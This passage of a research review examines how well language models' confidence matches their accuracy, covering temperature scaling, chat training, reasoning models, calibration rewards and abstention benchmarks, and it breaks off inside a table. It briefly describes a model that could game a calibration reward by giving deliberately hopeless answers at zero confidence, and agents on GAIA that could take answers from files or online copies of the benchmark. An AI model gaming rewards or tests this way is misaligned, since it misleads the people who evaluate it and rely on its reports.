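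*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* tested how well a temperature fitted on one kind of data works on another. It used four open models with preference training and a mix of multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other datasets. The table gives the models' ECE on this mix with no correction, with a temperature fitted on general instructions, and with one fitted on questions from the same mix. The last column gives the ECE for CALM, the paper's own method, trained on the general instructions.

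| Model | No correction | Temperature from general instructions | Temperature from the same mix | CALM from general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 |

With suitable questions, a single number brought every model below 0.06. With the wrong questions, it made two of the four models worse.

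CALM moves the correction into training. Its inner level trains the model's weights on log loss to keep answers accurate, while its outer level adjusts a separate temperature and offset for each token in the vocabulary to make predictions on held-out questions less concentrated. This lowered ECE on all four models, but Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The search for training settings allowed this drop because it picked the lowest ECE among settings that kept at least 80% of the original accuracy. The outer level also only pushes toward lower confidence, which would hurt a model that is already too cautious. An operator with labelled questions of the right kind would have done better on every model with plain temperature scaling.

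### Base models against their chat versions

The early evidence fits the sharpening account. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Their RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this across several tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also shows worse calibration after RLHF. On a subset of MMLU, the base version of GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007, compared with 0.074 after RLHF.

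Comparing a model before and after chat training cannot show which training step worsened calibration. Zhu and colleagues tested the steps separately on LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. They measured calibration on predicting ordinary text, on naming the right entity in Wikipedia sentences, and on MMLU. Instruction tuning worsened calibration, especially when another language model had written the training examples. Subsequent RLHF left calibration roughly unchanged. Accuracy stayed broadly stable throughout, so changes in accuracy do not explain the worse calibration.

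Rewards alone don't easily explain why instruction tuning harms calibration, because instruction tuning uses the same log loss as base training. The training text is different, though. One of the instruction sets, Alpaca, has 52,000 examples from a single GPT model, whose replies probably vary less than human writing. A model that learns to predict such uniform text well should become more confident, and it may carry that confidence over to factual questions. Repeated passes over a small set of examples could have the same effect. Training only a small number of added weights limited the harm, which is consistent with overfitting.

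*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It measured the probability that base, chat and reasoning models from five providers assigned to each answer letter on MMLU, science questions, school mathematics and the graduate-level set GPQA. Many chat models put nearly all their probability on one letter whatever the question. In most families, the chat models were less well calibrated than the base models, with Mistral's the main exception.

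Müller and colleagues call this pattern polarization and distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence. An overconfident model can still give its wrong answers slightly lower scores, and temperature scaling can widen those differences. A fully polarized model gives every answer the same score, so its scores can't help decide when to abstain, even if high accuracy on an easy test keeps its ECE low.

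Calibration in reasoning models varied by developer. GPT-OSS and Mistral's Magistral tended to settle on one option early in their written reasoning, and their letter probabilities collapsed as in chat models. Qwen3 and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs compared several options in writing, and their probabilities stayed at least as well calibrated as those of base models. Differences in training are a plausible cause, but the developers have not published enough detail to test this. The comparisons with base models are also imperfect, because the chat version of Llama 3.3 is paired with the base version of Llama 3.1, and GPT-OSS has no public base version.

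The benchmark's 685,000 responses come from a different experiment, which tested 12 chat and reasoning models and no base models. Each model answered every question ten times, writing out its reasoning each time, and Müller and colleagues compared stated confidence, P(True), a score built from token probabilities, and agreement among the ten answers. Only agreement was well calibrated. P(True) was close to 1 for many models, as one would expect if polarization affects the word "True" as it does the answer letters.

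Agreement may remain informative because each written argument can make its conclusion nearly certain, while ten separate arguments reach different conclusions. But the multiple-choice figures slightly overstate the models' performance, because the models were prompted to judge each option separately and correctly rejecting a wrong option counted as a success. A model that rejected all four options would have scored 75%.

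### The 80-model survey

A 2025 survey by Tao and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They reported that the chat versions of Qwen3 had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base versions on MMLU-Pro, whichever confidence score they used. They reported a further gain from Qwen3's reasoning mode, and found that hedging language worked better than stated percentages or token probabilities.

Each model answered with a short analysis, a letter and a percentage, and the prompt asked it to hedge its wording if it was unsure. All three scores came from that one response. Llama 4 Maverick rated the hedging after a script removed the percentage. The next table averages the published results over the six sizes of Qwen3 that have all three versions, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters.

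| | Base | Chat | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 51% | 73% |
| ECE, stated percentage | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ECE, token probability | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| ECE, hedging | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| AUROC, stated percentage | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, hedging | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The token-probability row for ECE runs against the paper's own summary. The base version was better calibrated at every one of the six sizes. On the signal closest to the one in the earlier studies, then, this survey also shows calibration getting worse after chat training. The gains are in the percentages, which base models have had little training to produce on request, and in error ranking. (The paper describes its result as in line with that of Zhu and colleagues, who in fact reported harm from instruction tuning.)

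The two studies still differ in ways that affect the comparison.

| | Müller and colleagues, letter experiment | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Token score | probability of the answer letter | average over the whole response |
| Prompt | three worked examples, reply with a letter | analysis, letter, percentage and hedging |
| Options | four | up to ten |
| Unusable responses | nearly eliminated by forcing a letter | dropped, 17% on average |

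The token score, averaged over a whole response, mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, so chat training can raise it without changing the model's certainty about the letter. The base models had trouble with the prompts in both studies. With the prompt Müller and colleagues chose, base models put an average of 24% of their probability on the four letters, compared with 99% for chat models. Rescaling the letter probabilities to add up to 1 clearly improved a base model's calibration, but a different prompt could still change the comparison.

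Results from other tasks are mixed too. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on sorting user requests by purpose and found that instruction tuning did not generally worsen calibration. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was lower in the chat version (0.066) than in the base version (0.173). Polarized letter probabilities are common after chat training, but whether a chat model's confidence is worse than its base version's depends on the confidence signal and the task.

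### How much reasoning mode adds

Higher accuracy accounts for much of the apparent gain in calibration from reasoning mode. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives the mean confidence. For the percentages Qwen3-8B states, ECE is 0.32 and accuracy 0.59 without reasoning, compared with 0.07 and 0.84 with it. Both pairs add up to 0.91. If the model was overconfident at every level in both modes, its mean confidence did not change, and its ECE fell because it answered more questions correctly.

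The accuracy figures are uncertain. Reasoning models sometimes ran out of space before giving an answer, and the survey dropped those responses. Hard questions probably produce more of these responses, so dropping them would raise measured accuracy. For the largest Qwen3 model in reasoning mode, the paper reports 67% accuracy in its text and 88% in its results table. It doesn't explain the gap, which could come from counting unusable responses as wrong in one figure and excluding them from the other.

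The improvement in error ranking is harder to attribute to accuracy alone. The average AUROC of token probabilities rose from 0.64 to 0.78, and higher accuracy does not mechanically raise AUROC. In LifeEval, reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models at nearly equal accuracy, which also suggests a benefit beyond getting more answers right. But the Qwen3 comparison is between two modes of the same model, so it shows the effect of reasoning before answering rather than the effect of reasoning training on confidence.

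### Why hedging came out ahead

Averaged over all 80 models, hedging beat the next-best score by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC. Much of the advantage comes from weak models. The smallest Qwen3 base model was right on 27.5% of the questions, and its percentages had an AUROC of 0.50, but its hedging score had an AUROC of 0.78. The hedging score was partly detecting garbled output. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often ignored the requested format, and that the rating model gave low confidence to those responses, many of which were wrong.

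The advantage of hedging over stated percentages mostly disappears for stronger models. GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.748 with both methods. Stated percentages did slightly better than hedging for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.755 against 0.747) and for DeepSeek's reasoning model (0.776 against 0.741). Measuring hedging requires a second model to rate the tone of the answers, and operators of capable models have little reason to pay for one.

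Agreement among ten extra samples was the strongest signal for the larger Qwen3 models. For the 32-billion-parameter version without reasoning, it had an AUROC of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.08, while no score from a single response had an AUROC above 0.71 or an ECE below 0.15. This supports Müller and colleagues' finding about agreement, but for the 8-billion-parameter version, agreement had an ECE of 0.23 and ranked errors no better than hedging did.

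When hedging was the confidence score, models ranked their errors over 10% better in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Compressing the Qwen3 models to lower numerical precision usually changed the results by less than 5%.

### Rewards for honest confidence

If rewards can distort confidence, a different reward might repair it. *CALIBER*, from June 2026, tested this by training two models with 7 and 30 billion weights on mathematics problems. The models stated their confidence as part of each response. The simplest calibration reward is one minus the squared error of the stated confidence *c*:

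$$R = 1 - (c - z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so honest confidence earns the most on average. The reward for correct answers has to remain alongside it. Otherwise a model could give deliberately hopeless answers with zero confidence and collect the full calibration reward.

*CALIBER* has the model state its confidence twice, before and after its reasoning. The first number should match the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed, and the second should match the result of that particular attempt. The table compares this method with simpler rewards on held-out problems of the same kind.

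| Training | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 7B: accuracy | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC | 30B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.208 | 0.644 | 76.1% | 0.137 | 0.609 | 75.1% |
| Right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| Right answers and confidence before reasoning | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| Right answers and confidence after reasoning | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
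| *CALIBER* (both) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

Rewarding only right answers made the models more accurate but reduced their stated confidence to almost pure noise. The reward doesn't depend on the stated percentage, so it does nothing to keep that percentage informative. This is direct evidence that a common form of reasoning training can harm stated confidence, regardless of how reasoning affects it in the finished Qwen3 models.

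When confidence before reasoning was the only calibration target, the 30-billion-weight model behaved like Model A in the ten-question table, with an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC barely above chance. For confidence after reasoning, the simple Brier reward did about as well as the two-number method at this size, so the extra number mainly helped the smaller model. These in-domain results slightly overstate performance, because the stage reported from each training run was chosen by its scores on the same problems.

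The benefit partly carried over to other subjects. On TriviaQA, the larger model's ECE fell from 0.298 to 0.111 and its AUROC rose from 0.597 to 0.857, although it had been trained only on mathematics. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model was right about 5% of the time, and its ECE of 0.399 implies a mean confidence of around 45%. This was a large improvement from over 90% before training, but its confidence scores were still far too high to use as probabilities.

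Reinforcement learning may not be the best way to train stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that its method, CalibSFT, beat reinforcement-learning baselines on every measure of calibration and error ranking across familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks.

### What a model learns when it trains on its own accuracy

A model can learn to predict its errors by noticing that it is undecided between answers, or by learning which topics it tends to get wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separated the two. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics did not appear in training. Before training, the models'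 stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on test questions, with a correlation of 0.04. Afterwards, a trained readout of their activations reached 0.73. (The change from stated numbers to a readout may account for some of the gain.)

They then compared the predictions with a measure of how concentrated the model's answer probabilities were. With *H* as the entropy of those probabilities and *M* as the number of options,

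$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. A model that gives a probability of 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. If the favored option is wrong, the model's accuracy on that question is 0.01, despite its high consistency.

On medical questions, one Qwen3.5 model's accuracy predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model predicted high accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer, and it never predicted an accuracy below the chance level of 25%. The reverse was true on arithmetic, where the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test problems were much more similar to the training problems than one medical specialty is to another.

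Distance from the training data appears to explain the difference. After training on arithmetic, models' predictions tracked their real accuracy on arithmetic but followed consistency more closely on science and medicine. Predictions steadily shifted toward consistency as individual questions became less similar to the training set. Consistency also emerged earlier in training. Yax and colleagues suggest that a false belief and a true one can produce the same internal signal, so a model can recognize its confident errors only where it has already seen how it performs.

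The experiment used compressed models and multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently. For models like those tested, calibration training will detect confident errors mainly on questions that resemble the graded ones. On other questions, it relies on how concentrated the answer probabilities are, and polarization removes that information from many chat models.

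## Whether more capable models know better when they are wrong

Even when chat training pushes the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters toward 1, they can remain slightly lower for wrong answers. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues found that this difference was clearer in more accurate chat models, and they predicted that it would keep growing as models improved. They did not expect calibration to improve in the same way. If they were right, a more accurate model's probabilities would better separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but an operator would still have to rescale them before using them as estimates of accuracy.

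### The 2024 prediction

Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice sets: MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and WinoGrande (choosing which of two words fits a gap in a sentence). The models answered with a letter, without reasoning or worked examples, and the confidence score was the probability of that letter. The table shows results for ten of the models, averaged over the five sets and two wordings of the prompt.

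| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.82 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.62 |
| Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.86 |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which was not statistically significant.

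AUROC rose with every step in size within both the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. But Llama 3 8B matched Llama 2 70B on both accuracy and AUROC with about a ninth of the weights.

The family also made a large difference. Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo were about equally accurate, but their AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.76. SOLAR's AUROC was no higher than Llama 2 13B's, although SOLAR was 20 points more accurate. Among the eight models with accuracies between 50% and 70%, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is about −0.1. A narrow range of accuracies weakens any correlation, but this one disappears, so the overall trend comes from four weak models close to chance and two strong ones well above the rest.

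Lucky guesses may explain part of the trend. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of four-option questions, guesses on the rest, and always gives its guesses a lower score than the answers it knows. A quarter of the guesses are right, which adds *g* = (1 − *k*)/4 to its accuracy. No score can distinguish those from the wrong guesses, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{k + g/2}{k + g}$$

Even a model that can tell perfectly when it is guessing will have a higher AUROC when its accuracy is higher. If it guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, then knowing 10% of the answers gives it an accuracy of 32.5% and an AUROC of 0.65. Knowing 80% raises its accuracy to 85% and its AUROC to 0.97. The 14 real models fell short of this ideal, but some of their improvement could have come from guessing less often. The trend might be weaker when models have to write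 their own answers, because lucky guesses are then much rarer.

The calibration half of the prediction remains uncertain because the test included only 14 models. The correlation of −0.21 between accuracy and calibration error has a 95% interval of roughly −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration error could fall substantially as accuracy rises and a test of this size might still not detect it.

### Agents that rate their own work

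In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse pattern on one of two agent benchmarks. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions, the agent browses the web, opens files and runs code to find a short answer. On τ-bench, it handles customer requests for an airline and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the right state. Each agent attempted every task five times. After each attempt, the researchers prompted it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, with the whole transcript in view.

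Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially in the Claude family. Error ranking generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The next table shows six of the 15 agents on GAIA. The figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page, with calibration and Brier scores converted so that lower is better.

| Agent's accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
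|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 33.2% | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 68.5% | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 73.3% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 76.2% | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 79.2% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Across the 15 agents, accuracy correlates with ECE at −0.77 and with AUROC at −0.32. The most accurate agent had the lowest AUROC, while the least accurate one, which failed seven tasks in eight, had an AUROC of 0.73. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages its figures over both benchmarks, and in those averages accuracy correlates with ECE at −0.91 and with AUROC at 0.53. The correlation with AUROC, which measures error ranking, therefore changes sign when τ-bench counts for half.

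Much of the improvement in calibration may come from higher accuracy. An agent that claimed 100% confidence on every task and succeeded on 79.2% of them would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.21. The most accurate agent's figures are 0.21 and 0.20, so its confidence was probably close to 100% on almost every task. The agent with 68.5% accuracy is an exception. Its ECE of 0.03 and AUROC of 0.80 show that a fairly accurate agent can be well calibrated and also good at distinguishing its successes from its failures.

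The two studies disagree clearly only about error ranking. For calibration error, the 95% interval on GAIA is about −0.92 to −0.43, which overlaps with the interval from the 14 chat models. For AUROC, the intervals are −0.71 to 0.23 on GAIA and 0.53 to 0.94 for the chat models, with no overlap. (All of these intervals treat the models as independent, although many are siblings, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

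The choice of signal is one likely reason for the disagreement, since letter probabilities can reflect smaller doubts than stated percentages, which cluster on a few values. Lucky guesses may also contribute, since they are less likely on GAIA, which requires an exact answer and offers no options.

The kind of failure probably matters too. A weak agent often fails visibly, for example when a tool returns an error or a search finds nothing, and the confidence prompt included an instruction to consider any errors encountered. A stronger agent gets past those obstacles, and its remaining failures may look like successes in the transcript. Its AUROC could then fall even if it had become better at judging any given piece of work. Neither study tests this explanation. If it is correct, the errors that remain as agents improve will be harder to detect.

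Faults in the benchmarks also affect the results. Of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, 24 contain errors such as wrong answer keys, so an agent that is confident and solves one of these tasks correctly can be marked wrong and appear overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26, and calibration improved markedly. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of 26 tasks fails only about five, which is very little data for estimating an AUROC. On GAIA, an audit found that agents could get the answers from a file in their working directory or from online copies of the benchmark. The final version of the study blocked access to both.

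### Small models against large ones

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, September 2026) casts further doubt on the idea that better models rank their errors better. The study compared GPT-4.1 with four open models, the smallest of which, Ministral-3-3B, has 3 billion weights. The models wrote their own answers to questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU and the medical entrance exams in MedMCQA. Most of the nine confidence scores were variants of P(True), some of which gave the model four of its own sampled answers or added "none of the above" as an option.

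| Question set | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | Accuracy, Ministral | P(True) AUROC, GPT-4.1 | P(True) AUROC, Ministral | Best AUROC, GPT-4.1 | Best AUROC, Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 65% | 36% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 56% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| MedMCQA | 42% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Accuracy rose with model size on every question set, but AUROC did not vary systematically with size. The most accurate of the five models never had the highest AUROC. GPT-4.1 did have a clearly higher AUROC than Ministral on TruthfulQA. Its questions invite common misconceptions, and a small model may be more likely to endorse a misconception it has just repeated.

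The "best" columns make the models look better than they are, because Kapikiran and colleagues picked the best of nine scores separately for each model and question set, using the same questions they report on. The P(True) columns avoid this problem and still show no consistent advantage for GPT-4.1. However, the five models come from four developers, so the study cannot separate the effect of size from that of family. The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the five models tested.

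On every question set, the confidence score that worked best for GPT-4.1 was different from the one that worked best for Ministral. A comparison that uses only one score can therefore favor a model simply because that score suits it. On TruthfulQA, for example, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.53 with the length-normalized probability of the answer and 0.71 with P(True), while Ministral's AUROCs with the two scores were within 0.01 of each other.

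Size also has little effect on entropy calibration, meaning how closely a model's uncertainty while it writes matches its error in predicting human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found that base models from Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 became too uncertain as their output grew longer. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the gap between uncertainty and prediction error by only about 11% on ordinary text, compared with about half on computer code. Instruction tuning reduced the uncertainty, leaving the largest tuned models with too little. These results concern whole passages, so they are only indirect evidence about answers to questions, but they suggest that size alone won't make models calibrated.

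### Stated confidence in 15 closed models

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published a comparison of 15 closed models on 200 private four-option questions, divided equally into four groups. The first group tests spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The second tests exact arithmetic, and the third asks for a particular word from a well-known book. The fourth asks about practically unknowable facts, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and stated its confidence.

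| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Guessing at random and stating 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than a model would by guessing and honestly reporting its chance of being right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score is about what a model would get by claiming certainty on every question and being wrong on 37% of them. Nearly all of its stated confidence values were either close to 25% or above 80%, while Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range.

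In every family, the larger model of a generation had the lower Brier score. Claude Opus beat Claude Sonnet at each release, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is the most consistent evidence in favor of larger models, but it does not show that they spot their errors better, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues take as evidence that newer models are not always better calibrated. But Flash-Lite is also Google's small, cheap model, so its size may have mattered more than its generation.

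One way to allow for accuracy is to compare each Brier score with *a*(1 − *a*), the score for stating the average accuracy *a* on every question. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, which gives a comparison score of 0.143, and its actual score was 0.103, about 28% lower. The human volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, which gives 0.208, and scored 0.105, about 50% lower. (The volunteer's accuracy in the four groups averages 66%, which does not match the overall 70.5%, but using 66% would make the volunteer's reduction larger.) A single person with internet access and a minute per question is a weak human baseline, but the comparison shows how a more accurate model can match the Brier score of someone who is better at judging their own answers.

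The paper's headline claim that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated has weak support, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tie to three decimal places. The test also has too few questions to separate the standard and high settings of GPT-5. Refusals complicate the comparison between families, because the scoring replaced each one with a random answer at 25% confidence. OpenAI's models and Gemini 2.5 often declined to quote from books, mostly on copyright grounds. A model with a cautious copyright policy therefore gets the score of a calibrated guesser on those questions, even if it could have answered them correctly.

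### Abstention on hard factual questions

AA-Omniscience tests whether models decline to answer when they don't know, without asking for a number. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstentions and partly right answers count as zero. If *r* is the share of all questions that a model gets right and *w* the share it gets wrong, the two main figures are

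$$\text{net score} = 100\,(r - w), \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{w}{1 - r}$$

An answer with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so a model gains by answering whenever *p* is above 0.5.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly, answers 5% incorrectly and declines 5% has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only about 5% of its answers are wrong. Accepted error, which is *w*/(*r* + *w*) if partly right answers are ignored, is a better guide to how often users would see a wrong answer.

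A model with very little knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. A model this small can't answer many of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all the ones it couldn't answer, which were probably most of the test.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions, down from 6,000. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. At the start of November, the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, at 68%, and Gemini 4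 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. No GPT model was in the top three on any of these measures, and no open-weight model was in the top three for net score or accuracy. GPT-6 Astra had led on the older questions in September with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

The next table works out coverage and accepted error from the published figures, again ignoring partly right answers.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Accepted error |
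|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 40% | 88% | 94% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 50% | 77% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 94% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 90% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 63% | 7% |

The accuracy figures for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from Artificial Analysis, and their hallucination rates come from karozieminski's *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from the article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

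GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got almost the same share of questions right, but GPT-5.5 gave far more wrong answers. Accuracy alone does not show this difference, as was also the case with Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong, compared with one in fourteen of Gemini 4 Carbon's. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

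A model can have a lower hallucination rate because it is better at recognizing its errors or just because it declines more often. The two Gemini 3 models help to separate these explanations. Gemini 3 Pro answered 94% of questions and got 54% of all questions right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77% and got 55% right. If Gemini 3 Pro had reduced its coverage to 77% by declining at random, its share of right answers would have fallen to about 44%. Unless Gemini 3.1 Pro could also answer many more questions correctly, the additional questions it declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong. Gemini 3 Pro might have been able to do the same if its training had encouraged it to decline, since the benchmark records whether a model chose to answer, not how well it could rank its answers.

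Claude's results moved in the other direction. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. For both to be true, its accuracy must have risen by roughly 8 to 10 points. When Opus 5 did not have the correct answer, it was more likely than Opus 4.8 to give a wrong one instead of abstaining.

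These changes reversed the families' reputations within a year. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. By June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's score to accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. Fable 5 also handed 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8, so its score reflects both models. The hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 88% to 11% over roughly the same period, though on different versions of the test. Net scores rose greatly over the year, but neither a model's family nor its accuracy reliably predicted how often it would answer when it should have declined.

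## Choosing when the model should abstain

A developer decides how readily its model declines to answer, and that can change from one release to the next. An operator with a confidence score can set a separate cutoff, as follows:

1. Decide how many right answers it would take to make up for one wrong answer.
2. Collect questions from the intended use and grade the model's answers to them.
3. Use some of these questions to find the threshold with the best result.
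4. Check that threshold on the rest.
5. Report coverage together with accepted error, and the number of accepted answers behind them.

The questions should come from the intended use because a score that works well on one kind of question can work poorly on another. When Plaut and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo's letter probabilities, AUROC was 0.85 on school science questions but only 0.63 on WinoGrande's fill-in-the-gap sentences.

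### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for *c* = 1, 0.67 for *c* = 2, 0.75 for *c* = 3 and 0.9 for *c* = 9. Chow's penalties in the ten-question example, 1 for an error and 0.25 for an abstention, are equivalent to *c* = 3 because, compared with abstaining, a right answer lowers the penalty by 0.25 and a wrong one raises it by 0.75.

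Real costs convert in the same way. Suppose a declined question goes to an expert who charges $5, and an undetected error costs $45. A right answer then saves $5 and a wrong one loses a net $40, so *c* = 40/5 = 8 and the threshold is 0.89. Some operators may also want to reward an abstention when the answer would have been wrong, and *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) defines its risk level by the value of such an abstention. A reward of *u* points has the same effect on the threshold as raising *c* by *u*.

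The rule assumes that *p* is the true probability. A model that states a confidence of 0.9 for every answer but is right 60% of the time clears the threshold for *c* = 2 on every question. It loses 0.2 points per question on average, so abstaining from every question would score better.

A threshold fitted to graded answers avoids this problem. The operator tries each possible threshold, adds up the points, and keeps the one with the highest total. Only the order of the scores matters, so the threshold might be 0.97 for an overconfident model, or 14.2 for a score that isn't a probability. Calibration is still convenient when the point values change, because the formula gives the new threshold directly. Without calibration, the operator has to repeat the search, but can reuse the same graded answers.

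### A trial with 20 labelled questions

Plaut and colleagues tested this on their 14 chat models, using the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score. They drew 20 questions at random, picked the threshold that earned each model the most points on those questions, and applied it to the test questions. The table shows points per 100 questions for ten of the models. The last two columns are for *c* = 2 and were calculated from the published scores and abstention rates.

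| Model | *c* = 1, always answering | *c* = 1, threshold | *c* = 2, always answering | *c* = 2, threshold | Coverage | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −19.0 | −6.4 | −78.5 | −6.6 | 13% | 51% |
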